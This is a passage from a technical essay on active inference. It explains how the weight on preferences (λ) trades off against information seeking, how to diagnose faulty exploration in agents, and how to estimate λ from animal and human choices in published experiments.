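At λ = 0.25, the agent permanently gives up half its reward to track a fact that it may never use. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If the context determines which action is right, frequent checks may be worth the lost reward.

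Forgetting has a similar effect on beliefs about parameters. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each of two equally likely outcomes and at every step loses 10% of the counts it has added. The total count levels off at 12, so each new observation still yields about 0.04 nats of information. Without forgetting, the yield would fall to about 0.0005 nats after 1,000 observations.

Slow learning can be mistaken for preferences that are too flat. When Schwartenbeck and colleagues reduced a simulated rat's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05, it needed about a third of the experiment to learn that a risky arm gave a reward only 25% of the time. It stayed curious for longer, although its preferences were the same. When the rat began with weak beliefs about the whole maze, it was also curious about irrelevant things such as the starting position, which was then as informative as either arm.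 The rat used its first choices to try all three.

### Noise and faulty measures of information

A screen might show 1,000 dots, each black or white at random. An agent that knows the probability of white can't learn anything from the screen, so the exact information gain is zero. If it doesn't yet know that probability, it can learn it, but the gain soon becomes small. For a single dot, the gain falls from 0.193 nats on the first look to about 0.005 on the hundred-and-first.

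Some agents use prediction error as a substitute for information gain. Nobody can predict the dots on the screen, so the average error stays at 0.693 nats per dot, or 693 nats per look, however long the agent watches. λ would have to be about 700 for one unit of utility to outweigh a look at the screen, and at that λ the agent would ignore every useful cue. The remedy is therefore a better measure of information gain, not a higher λ. A bonus for rarely seen images fails in the same way as prediction error, because almost every frame is new.

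Even a measure that shrinks with experience can be too large at first. *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data* (Smith, Friston and Whyte, 2022) explains how to build agents of this kind. Its code, *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, approximates novelty from the inverse of the counts. With two possible outcomes, the approximation equals 1 divided by twice the total count, the same bonus as in the bandit formula. The table compares it with the exact gain, in nats.

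| Starting count for each of two outcomes | Exact gain from one observation | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

The approximation is good once the agent has some experience, but with small counts it can exceed 0.693 nats, the most information that an observation with two possible outcomes can provide. This probably affected the simulations with the safe and risky arms. The reference agent started with counts of 0.25 and at first strongly preferred the risky arm, even though that arm's utility was 1 nat lower, so its novelty term must have been larger than 1 nat. With the same utilities, an agent that calculates information exactly should start with the safe arm.

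For agents built from neural networks, calculating information gain exactly is usually impractical. A common substitute is ensemble disagreement, in which several models predict the same outcome and the spread of their predictions is used as an estimate of the information still to be gained. This measure handles pure noise better than prediction error does. Suppose five models each estimate a fair coin's probability of heads from their own tosses. With 25 tosses each, their estimates typically differ by about 0.1. With 2,500 tosses each, they differ by only about 0.01, even though individual tosses are still unpredictable.

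Models can also agree because they all miss the same thing. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found an example in a simulated car that plans by active inference. Its world model, a network that predicts how the car's situation will develop, turns camera images into an internal state. The planner simulates how that state would change over the next 12 to 15 steps. Five prediction heads forecast each transition, and their disagreement serves as the epistemic term.

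A separate detector was trained to tell from the internal state whether there was an obstacle ahead. Its score is the probability that it ranks a scene with an obstacle above a clear one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.85 on states based on real images. On imagined states it scored 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15, so the imagined states were gradually losing information about the obstacle. Disagreement between the five heads should have risen to signal this loss, but as a detector of obstacles it stayed near chance, scoring 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15.

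Without direct access to the obstacles' coordinates, the car avoided none of them. Giving disagreement more weight, as a designer might if goal pursuit seemed to outweigh information seeking, would only have amplified a signal that did not distinguish the dangerous scenes from the safe ones. Sharper preferences didn't help either, since the car hit the obstacles both when its preference for clear scenes over scenes with obstacles was 1.1 nats and when it was 133 nats. The study used a single trained model, and part of the detector's decline may reflect that Kwon and colleagues trained it on real images rather than imagined states. Still, the disagreement scores are so close to chance that they show how an information term can fail without any visible sign in its value.

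### When curiosity runs out

An agent with flat preferences in a stable world eventually has no reason to choose one action over another. The flat agent in the table reached this point when it stayed put about as often as it entered either arm. This is drift rather than exploration, because its choices no longer depend on what it could learn.

Drift can also occur when λ is small but not zero. Suppose one option has one more unit of utility than another, and neither is informative. At λ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the agent chooses the better option only 52% of the time. With nothing left to learn, only the product γλ matters, so raising γ to 16 increases this to 83% and raising it to 50 increases it to 99%, though no value of γ helps if λ is exactly zero. Raising γ doesn't change the exchange rate between utility and information, so the agent remains as willing as before to give up utility to investigate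 something new. Raising λ to 5 instead would also give 99%, but it would reduce that willingness fifty-fold.

Two faults described earlier can be mistaken for drift. An agent with preferences over states may favour policies whose results it can predict only vaguely, and an agent that learns its preferences may come to prefer whatever it sees most often, as the agents facing grey walls did.

### How sharp preferences make an agent rigid

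An agent with sharp preferences can miss good options because it never tries them. Whether it corrects a wrong first guess depends on whether that guess was too optimistic or too pessimistic. Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave one rat very optimistic beliefs about a risky arm that paid only 25% of the time. It went there several times, was disappointed, and changed its mind. Another rat had pessimistic beliefs about an arm that paid 75% of the time. It never went there, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected those beliefs.

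The pessimistic rat had the reference preferences, and weakening its starting counts would correct its mistake directly. Lowering λ would be a poor way to do it. If its starting counts were 2 for an empty arm and 0.25 for a reward, the rat expected a reward 11% of the time, which put the risky arm 3.33 nats behind the safe one. One visit offers 0.127 nats of exact information, so the designer would have to shrink all the utilities to about 4% of their size before the rat tried the arm. The rat would then be willing to give up about 26 times as much utility for a nat of information everywhere else in the maze.

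Rigid agents also respond slowly to change. An agent notices when the option it is using gets worse, because its rewards fall, but not when an option it ignores gets better. In one simulation, the risky arm's odds switched from good to bad after trial 16 of 32. A rat with no initial opinion about the odds had learned to skip the cue, found the arm empty on trial 17, and went back to reading the cue. A rat that had started out 97% sure the odds were good took several trials after the switch to start reading it again.

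Their preferences were the same, so the delay came from confidence, but a high λ can also lengthen the delay. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that an arm gives a reward 75% of the time rather than 25%, and reading a cue about the odds means giving up one unit of utility. The cue would provide 0.14 nats of information at first, 0.29 after one unrewarded visit and 0.53 after two. At λ = 0.2 the agent reads the cue after one unrewarded visit, and at λ = 0.5 after two. At λ = 1 it never reads the cue, unless its planner accounts for how the information would improve later choices. It can still leave the arm when the arm's expected utility falls far enough, but if the arm later recovers, the agent will have no evidence that it should return.

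A third kind of rigidity occurs when the preferences give some outcomes almost no probability. If every policy has some chance of leading to an outcome that the preferences give zero probability, all the policies get infinitely bad scores and the agent can't rank them. Programmers therefore add a small constant to each probability before taking the logarithm, and that constant becomes the effective λ.

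One script by Smith and colleagues sets the preferences for two outcomes to 1 and 0 and adds exp(−16) before taking logarithms, which gives the unwanted outcome a penalty of 16 nats. Two policies that lead to that outcome with probabilities of 18% and 50% have risk scores of 2.41 and 7.31, a difference of 4.9 nats. Another script in the same collection uses a constant of 0.01 in its logarithms. With that value, the penalty would be about 4.6 nats and the difference between the two policies would fall to 1.3 nats.

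The choice of constant also determines how much risk the agent will accept to gain information. To learn the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, it would accept a rise of 4 percentage points in the chance of the unwanted outcome with the smaller constant and 15 with the larger one. Neither figure is based on a judgement of how bad the outcome is. A designer can avoid this problem by writing the log preferences directly, as utilities multiplied by λ, instead of starting from probabilities of 1 and 0.

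### Taking or skipping a hint

The tutorial's main example shows that precision is hard to judge from a single choice. An agent faces two slot machines and doesn't know which is better. It can play at once or first ask for a hint. A win has a utility of w if the agent plays at once and w/2 after the hint, while a loss has a utility of −ℓ either way. A code comment on w reads "higher = more risk-seeking".

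To see why, suppose that the better machine wins 80% of the time, the worse one wins 20%, and the hint is always right. Playing at once has an expected utility of 0.5w − 0.5ℓ, while asking for the hint and then playing the better machine has 0.4w − 0.2ℓ. The hint provides 0.5 nats more information than playing at once. With ℓ = 1, a closed-loop planner behaves as follows.

| Utility of a win (w) | What the hint adds to expected utility | Choice |
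|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1 | Takes the hint |
| 4 | −0.1 | Takes the hint, because the information makes up the difference |
| 8 | −0.5 | Indifferent |
| 10 | −0.7 | Plays at once |

An open-loop planner switches sooner. It treats the play after the hint as another even gamble, so each sequence that begins with the hint gives up w/4. If the planner doesn't update its beliefs between imagined steps, the hint is worth 0.693 nats. Suppose the list of policies has two sequences that begin with the hint and, for each machine, one that plays it immediately. At γ = 1, the hint is the best-supported first move until w reaches about 5.5.

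In this task, a stronger preference for winning does make the agent skip the hint, but raising w isn't the same as raising λ. Raising w makes wins matter more relative to losses, which changes the best choice. When w is more than three times ℓ, playing at once has the higher expected utility, so an agent that skips the hint is following its preferences correctly. Raising λ multiplies both utilities by the same factor. With w = 2 and ℓ = 1, the closed-loop agent takes the hint at every λ, and with w = 4 and ℓ = 1 it does so until λ reaches 5.

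A stronger dislike of losing can instead make the agent seek information before it plays. In *Tutorial 2*, Heins builds the same task in Python but leaves out the smaller payoff after the hint. The agent believes the hint is right 70% of the time and the better machine wins 80% of the time. With utilities of 2 for a win and −4 for a loss, the agent asked for the hint twice and then played the machine that the hints favoured. When Heins changed the utility of a loss to 0, the agent played a machine on its first move.

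Heins ran each version once and also changed how reliable the hint really was. That change can't explain the different first moves, though, because the agent had not yet received a hint and its own beliefs about hints were the same in both runs. The calculation for a planner that looks one step ahead gives the same moves:

- Playing a machine at random yields 0.193 nats of information, and the hint yields only 0.082.
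- With a loss at −4, a random play has an expected utility of −1, so the hint leads by 0.89 nats.
- With a loss at 0, a random play has an expected utility of +1, so playing leads by 1.11 nats.

The agent asked for the hint because asking was harmless. Playing a machine would have given it more information, so an agent that cared only about learning would have played one immediately. If we multiply the utilities of 2 and −4 by λ, the agent plays immediately when λ is below 0.11 and asks for the hint when λ is higher. Asking for the hint is therefore a sign of sharper preferences here, and an observer who took it as a sign of flat ones would be wrong.

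### Telling λ apart from its rivals

If a designer can rerun the agent, the most direct test of λ is to vary how much utility the agent gives up by choosing the informative option and plot how often it chooses that option. As Schwartenbeck and colleagues show, an information bonus shifts this curve sideways, while policy precision changes its steepness. The agent chooses the informative option half the time when the utility given up equals I/λ. For a cue with 0.693 nats of information, that point is at 0.69 units if λ is 1 and at 0.17 units if λ is 4. If the point is where the designer wants it, λ is right for that choice, even if the agent's behaviour seems erratic or monotonous.

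The test assumes that the agent's beliefs and its information measure are sound, so it helps to check those first. Confidence is the easiest to overlook because it can change abruptly. Neacsu and colleagues let some of their agents simplify their model of the rooms between training and testing, by comparing it with alternatives and dropping links that the evidence didn't support. After only ten rooms of training, these agents collected almost as much reward as they ever would and largely stopped exploring. Their utility for reward was still 3, but the simplification had made their beliefs about the rooms precise, which left less to be curious about. The simplification worked well because the researchers had chosen alternatives that reflected associations the agents had learned. With a poor set of alternatives, an agent could become just as confident about something false, and its behaviour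 would then look like the result of sharp preferences.

If the planning horizon ends before the choice that a cue would improve, the agent can also behave as though λ were high. Extending the horizon by one step distinguishes the two cases, provided the planner is closed-loop.

Each row of the table pairs a symptom with a possible cause other than λ, and gives a remedy that applies if the test comes out as described. If none of the tests confirms another cause, λ is the likely cause, and the designer should lower it if the agent ignores useful information or raise it if the agent gives up too much reward.

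| Symptom | Rival explanation | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices look random | γ is too low | Raise γ with λ fixed; the agent settles on the outcomes it should prefer | Keep the higher γ |
| The agent almost never varies its choice | γ is very high | Lower γ; other choices appear, but the most frequent one stays the same | Lower γ only if variety is useful |
| It returns to a cue it no longer needs | The cue itself has a positive utility | Give the agent the answer in advance; the visits continue | Set the cue's utility to zero |
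| It never tires of an unpredictable source | The information measure rewards noise | Replace the source with pure noise; the visits don't decline | Use information gain, or ensemble disagreement after checking it for blind spots |
| It explores a stable task for too long | The learning rate is low, or the agent forgets | Compare its beliefs with the frequencies it has observed; the beliefs lag behind | Raise the learning rate or reduce forgetting |
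| It never tries a good option | It is confident and wrong | Weaken its starting counts for that option; it tries the option | Use weaker starting counts |
| It returns to checking too late after a change | It expects the world to stay the same | Give it the true rate of change; it checks sooner | Model the change explicitly |
| It ignores a useful cue | The horizon is too short, or the planner is open-loop | Extend the horizon and let later actions depend on the cue; it reads the cue | Keep the better planner |
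| It overlooks a hazard that its sensors register | The world model loses the hazard when it imagines the future | Look for the hazard in the imagined states; the signal fades | Improve the world model |
| One unwanted outcome decides every choice | A numerical constant stands in for a zero probability | Change the constant; the ranking of policies changes | Write the log preferences directly |
| It skips a hint | The hint lowers the payoff by more than it helps | Compute expected utility without the information term; skipping scores higher | Leave λ alone, and change the utilities only if they are wrong |

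## Estimating preference precision from behaviour

A designer can look up λ in an agent's code. For an animal or a person, an observer has to infer it from choices, and choices also depend on the policy precision γ. Suppose one option has a utility advantage of Δu and its rival has an information advantage of ΔI. The log-odds of choosing the rival are

γ(ΔI − λΔu).

### Separating λ from γ

Suppose an observer repeatedly offers a subject two kinds of choice between options A and B. In the first, both options are equally informative, but B has one unit less utility. The subject chooses B 12% of the time, a log-odds of −2, so γλ = 2. In the second, the utilities are equal, but B also answers a fair yes-or-no question, a gain of 0.693 nats. The subject chooses B two-thirds of the time, a log-odds of 0.693, so γ = 1 and λ = 2.

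The second kind of choice is needed to distinguish this subject from one with γ = 4 and λ = 0.5. The product γλ is the same for both, so they would make the first kind of choice with the same probabilities, but in the second kind the other subject would take the informative option 94% of the time.

| How the options differ | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|
| In utility only | The product γλ |
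| In information only | γ |
| In both, with ΔI always r times Δu | The combination γ(r − λ) |
| In both, independently | γ and λ separately |

Subjects who choose freely tend to produce data close to the third row. As Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out, animals and people sample rewarding options more often, so they become least uncertain about the best options. This affects early choices less, because every option is still uncertain then.

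A badly chosen task can make reward seeking and information seeking look the same. Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, simulated one agent that sought only reward and another that sought only information. When one option never gave a reward and the other did half the time, both agents preferred the second option, one for its reward and the other for its uncertainty. When one option gave a reward half the time and the other always did, the reward seeker chose the certain reward and the information seeker chose the uncertain one.

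Even a good design needs many choices. With 100 choices of each kind, an estimated λ of 2 for the subject in the example would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 4. Most of this error comes from γ, because γ is the denominator of λ. Reducing the standard error of λ to 10% would take about 1,200 choices of each kind. If a subject hardly responds to information, the observer can often establish only a lower bound on λ.

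The calculation also assumes that the subject and the observer agree on how informative the options are. Suppose the same subject believes the cue is right only 80% of the time. The cue then offers 0.193 nats instead of 0.693, and the subject takes it 55% of the time when the utilities are equal. An observer who assumes that the subject trusts the cue completely would conclude that γ is 0.28 and λ is 7.2, mistaking distrust of the cue for very sharp preferences. Asking people how reliable they think a cue is, or letting them learn its reliability thoroughly beforehand, helps to avoid this error.

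### From design to fitted model

1. Vary utility and information independently. For example, combine utility losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with information gains of 0, 0.193 and 0.693 nats, so that every loss occurs with every gain. Some combinations should lie near the expected break-even point, because a choice that always goes the same way gives only a bound on λ. The information should be useless for later choices, or else the model has to include the planning that makes it useful.
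2. Simulate subjects with known values of λ and γ, using the number of trials that real subjects will complete.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices by finding the values that make them most probable, and check that these match the values used in the simulation.
4. Simulate subjects who follow rival models, fit every model to every set of choices, and count how often the right one wins.
5. Fit the models to the real choices, and report an interval for λ as well as a best estimate.
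6. Simulate choices from the winning model and check that they show the same patterns as the real ones.

Two studies from neighbouring fields illustrate steps 3 and 4. *Building momentum*, which models how people persist with long-term goals, drew 1,000 sets of parameters at random and tried to recover them. It recovered most of them accurately, but not discount factors near 0.5, which describe people who care little about later rewards. A test at a single λ therefore isn't enough, because a parameter can be recoverable in one part of its range and not in another. The paper also simulated 100 sets of choices from each of four models and tabulated which model was selected for each set.

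The second study, *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, had to separate the weight people give to others' interests from the randomness of their choices. In its simulations, the weight mainly changed how often people chose altruistically, while the inverse temperature mainly changed how variable their choices were. The same reasoning applies to λ and γ if the offers vary enough.

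The rival models should include plain randomness, in which the weight on information is zero, and a bonus for some other measure of uncertainty. The second is harder to rule out because active inference with a free λ also adds an information bonus to reward, and the two differ only in how the bonus depends on the situation. A perfect cue is worth 3.6 times as much as an 80% cue if information is measured in nats, but only 1.7 times as much if it is measured by the improvement in the accuracy of a guess (50 percentage points compared with 30). If a subject takes the perfect cue two-thirds of the time when the utilities are equal, it should take the 80% cue 55% of the time under the first measure and 60% under the second. Telling these apart would take roughly 650 choices, even if the response to the perfect cue were known exactly.

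### Recovering parameters from a simulated rat

Schwartenbeck and Friston demonstrated much of this procedure in the T-maze with utilities of +4, 0 and −4. They simulated 128 trials and used the rat's choices to estimate its preferences and the rate β of its prior on policy precision. A more erratic rat has a higher β.

They call the fitting problem "meta-Bayesian" because the observer forms beliefs about a subject who is also forming beliefs. For each candidate set of parameters, the program feeds the rat's observations into the model and computes the probability of the rat's actual choices under that model. It then adjusts the parameters until the fit, allowing for prior expectations about them, stops improving, which took 13 iterations in the example.

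The estimates were close to the true values but were pulled towards the prior mean. The prior had a standard deviation of 0.25, so if the choices alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.25, the final estimate lies halfway between that estimate and the prior mean. This pull protects against overfitting when data are scarce, but it also makes an unusual subject look more typical.

The rat's two moves in the maze can separate the two precisions. On a one-step calculation, the first moves all have the same expected utility, so the rat's preference for the cue over staying put reflects γ. After the cue, only utility matters, so the second move reflects γλ. With γ fixed at 1 and λ = 4, the rat would fail to take the indicated arm on about 4% of trials, or five in 128, which is just enough for a rough estimate of λ. With λ = 8, it would fail about once in 1,100 trials, so an observer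 with 128 trials could tell that λ is high but not whether it is 8 or 16.

Schwartenbeck and Friston also simulated two groups of eight subjects whose β differed by a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.135 within each group. The fitted values differed clearly between the groups (t = 6.6), and when they left out one subject at a time, they could predict that subject's group from β. When they repeated the simulation with no group difference, the model without group effects received a probability of about 0.7, which favours the absence of a difference, whereas an ordinary t-test could only have failed to find one.

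These results show that the method can recover a group difference in randomness when the model is exactly right, since the same model generated the choices. The groups had the same preferences, so the simulation didn't test whether the method can detect a group difference in λ.

### Snacks, colours and keeping options open

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 hungry students to choose between two lotteries 300 times. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, drawn from the six that the student had ranked in the middle. In half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks. At the end, the researchers played out one of the chosen lotteries for real.

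An agent that minimises risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, favours the lottery with more varied outcomes when expected utilities are equal. Its log-odds of choosing that lottery are γ(ΔH + λΔu), where ΔH is the lottery's advantage in entropy and Δu is its advantage in expected utility. A lottery over four equally likely snacks has 1.386 nats more entropy than one with a single snack. An expected-utility maximiser has no entropy term, so it should be nearly indifferent in these trials.

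In a regression that included expected utility, entropy and the variance of the utilities, entropy had a significant positive effect for 14 of the 20 people and a significant negative effect for three. In trials where the entropy model clearly favoured one lottery and the utility model did not, people chose the lottery with more entropy 75% of the time. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours that they would merely see on a screen, and again tended to choose the larger set.

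The researchers then fitted both models, estimating each person's utilities and γ from the choices. The table shows the model scores summed over all 20 people, with scores closer to zero being better.

| How the researchers set γ | With entropy | Expected utility only |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each person | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| The same for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

The entropy model won when γ could vary between people, but lost its advantage when everyone had the same γ. One person accounted for 182 of the 276 points in the first row, although the entropy model also scored better for 14 others. (The researchers' main comparison used a method that gives outliers less influence and also favoured the entropy model.)

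Identifiability complicates this comparison. In the entropy model, the entropy term has a fixed weight of one, so γ and the scale of the utilities have separate effects. In the utility model, doubling γ and halving all the utilities leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data determine only the product. The individual estimates also look unreliable, because 13 of the 20 people had at least one estimate at a limit set by the researchers (2 to 8 for γ, −10 to 10 for utilities). Still, the fitted utilities correlated well with people's own ratings of the snacks (r = 0.90), which suggests that the model captured the order of their preferences better than their sharpness.

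The study also can't distinguish a preference for entropy from a preference for more items. All snacks in a lottery were equally likely, so the entropy depended only on their number. A lottery with four snacks in which one has a 97% chance would separate the two preferences, because its entropy is only 0.17 nats. A preference for entropy isn't the same as curiosity either. The researchers describe it as keeping options open, and participants didn't need to learn anything to prefer the larger set.

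### Do higher stakes increase curiosity?

Choices about information with no practical use give a cleaner measure of preference precision. In these experiments, an animal chooses between two gambles, one of which comes with an early signal of the result. The signal doesn't make the reward arrive sooner or help the animal get more of it. Pigeons appear to prefer an option with a signal that is worth two pellets on average to three pellets for certain. If the signal distinguishes two possible amounts, it provides at most 0.693 nats of information. If utility is also proportional to pellets, the birds' λ would have to be below 0.693 per pellet, whatever their γ.

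Blanchard and colleagues offered rhesus macaques gambles for water. According to the University of Rochester, where they ran part of the study, the monkeys chose early information even when the prize was up to 25% smaller. This preference was stronger when more water was at stake.

The second finding conflicts with the simplest prediction of active inference. If both gambles offer the same amount of water, Δu is zero and the log-odds are γΔI, whether the prize is 75 or 315 microlitres. Blanchard and colleagues suggested that the value of information might instead multiply the value of the water.

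In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, Schwartenbeck and colleagues reply that γ may rise with the stakes, because larger rewards attract more attention. They simulated two gambles with even odds, setting γ to 0.5 when both offered nothing and 2 when both offered ten pellets. For a cue with 0.693 nats of information, this increase in γ would raise the share of informative choices from 59% to 80%. Their simulation closely resembled the monkeys' behaviour, but they chose the range of γ themselves, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible.

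The amount of water a monkey will give up for information could test the reply, because γ doesn't affect the break-even point. If utility is proportional to water and λ is fixed, a monkey should give up the same number of microlitres at any stake. A quarter of the prize is 19 microlitres at the lower stake and 79 at the higher one, so giving up a quarter both times would require a λ per microlitre about four times lower at the higher stake. No change in γ can produce this behaviour, but a utility that grows with the logarithm of the amount could, since losing a quarter would then always reduce utility equally. The additive account would therefore need both a logarithmic utility and a changing γ, while a multiplicative one would need neither.

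Neural evidence partly favours the additive account. Blanchard and colleagues found that different neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, responded to expected water and expected information. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that dopamine adjusts the precision of the choice. They predict that if researchers disrupted the dopamine input to this region, its neurons would add reward and information without the extra effect of higher stakes. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that people and monkeys combine reward and information by very similar rules, so the dispute probably matters for human choices too.

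*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes an explanation that doesn't require curiosity. Animals enjoy anticipating a reward, it suggests, and the surprise of good news strengthens that enjoyment. A larger reward gives an animal more to look forward to, so it would also strengthen the preference for early news. If this is right, an observer who fitted λ to such choices would be measuring the pleasure of anticipation.

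### Decoding a changing weight on curiosity

All these methods assume that the weight on information stays constant during the experiment. Konaka and Naoki developed a way to follow it from trial to trial. In their model, a subject values an option at

expected reward + c × expected information,

and chooses with inverse temperature β. If c is positive, it equals 1/λ when utility is measured in the same units as reward, and β equals γλ. The subject believes that reward probabilities drift, so it gradually loses confidence about any option it leaves alone.

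The observer assumes that c changes a little at random on each trial. A particle filter estimates c together with the subject's beliefs by tracking many possible histories and keeping those that best explain the choices. The filter accurately recovered the changes in c from artificial data that the same model had generated.

Konaka and Naoki then applied the method to public data from a rat choosing between two options whose reward probabilities sometimes switched. Over about 390 trials, the rat's estimated curiosity, c, was nearly always negative. The rat seemed to give up reward to avoid information, a behaviour that standard active inference cannot produce with any positive λ. Its curiosity rose when the probabilities changed, and rose fastest when the total information available from the two options was highest.

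A habit of repeating choices could produce the same result. In the model, confidence in an option rises each time the rat chooses it, so the option it has just chosen usually offers less information than the other. A rat that tends to repeat its choices will therefore seem to avoid information. The choice rule has no term for repetition, so a recovery test on data simulated from the same model can't reveal the problem. Simulating a rat with a habit and no interest in information, then fitting the model to its choices, would show how negative the estimate of c becomes from habit alone.

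Konaka and Naoki also tried keeping the weight on information fixed and letting the weight on reward change, which amounts to a changing λ with constant γ. The estimated desire for reward sometimes fell almost to zero after a switch. They rejected this version as implausible, because a hungry rat should not suddenly stop wanting food. They acknowledge that they can't choose between such models by fit alone, since almost any of them will fit if a parameter can change on every trial. They add that the method needs long records and can't follow abrupt changes in curiosity.

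Its first use with people in virtual reality doesn't meet these requirements well. Li and Wang (2025), in *Balancing Exploration and Cybersickness*, split each of 16 people's 12 minutes of movement into 90 eight-second intervals. They classed each interval as resting or accelerating and treated cybersickness, the nausea that virtual movement can cause, as a negative reward. They found mostly cautious behaviour, with more curiosity when the surroundings changed. But they used each person's acceleration to calculate whether that person was sick in an interval, so the action and its supposed consequence were partly the same measurement. They also report a link between curiosity and sickness questionnaires (p = 0.026), but the test divided 16 people among six categories.

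### Separate weights in human choices

Two more recent studies fit constant weights for reward and information in tasks designed for the purpose. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 25 people collected apples over 120 trials. A safe path always gave six apples, while a risky path gave an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random, and on some trials people could give up one apple to learn it before choosing.

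The model has separate weights for reward, information about the context and learning the odds, so it can describe someone who is curious about the odds but not about the context. It predicted choices better than two reinforcement learning models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Both of those models had an adjustable learning rate and temperature, and one also had an adjustable prior, but neither had a separate weight on uncertainty. The comparison therefore supports including information in the model, but doesn't show that active inference measures it better than another bonus would.

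People usually asked for the context. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of exploration, but someone who knows the odds and cares only about apples would ask too. With the context known, the best path gives an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after subtracting the apple given up to ask, compared with 6 without asking. Choices made without knowing the context are better evidence of curiosity, because both paths then give six apples on average and people can learn something only from the risky one. People chose the two paths about equally often, so either they had little interest in learning the odds or a dislike of variable rewards offset that interest.

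*Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026) compared a condition in which reward and information conflicted with one in which they did not. People drew coloured shapes from two bags, each of which contained mostly blue or mostly orange shapes. In the condition with the conflict, they earned rewards for drawing a target colour. In the other, they drew freely until the task stopped, without knowing when that would be, and then had to identify a bag's main colour. The main analysis used 27 people, and the researchers repeated it on a second sample of the same size.

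Their model has separate weights for the target colour and for uncertainty, a bias towards repeating the last choice, and an optional first phase in which a person samples one bag several times before turning to the other. The researchers checked that they could recover both the model and its parameters. When people were drawing for a target colour, the weight on the target was clearly positive, but the weight on uncertainty was not distinguishable from zero. Since λ corresponds to the target weight divided by the uncertainty weight, such data can show that λ is high but can't give it a definite value. When people only had to learn the colours, the weight on uncertainty was positive (p = 0.013), but this weight doesn't measure curiosity alone, because the researchers rewarded correct answers at the end.

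On the second to fifth draws, people who only had to learn the colours chose the bag they already knew more about, and only later turned to the more uncertain one. They were gathering evidence about one bag at a time, but without the repetition terms, the model could have wrongly implied that they disliked information.
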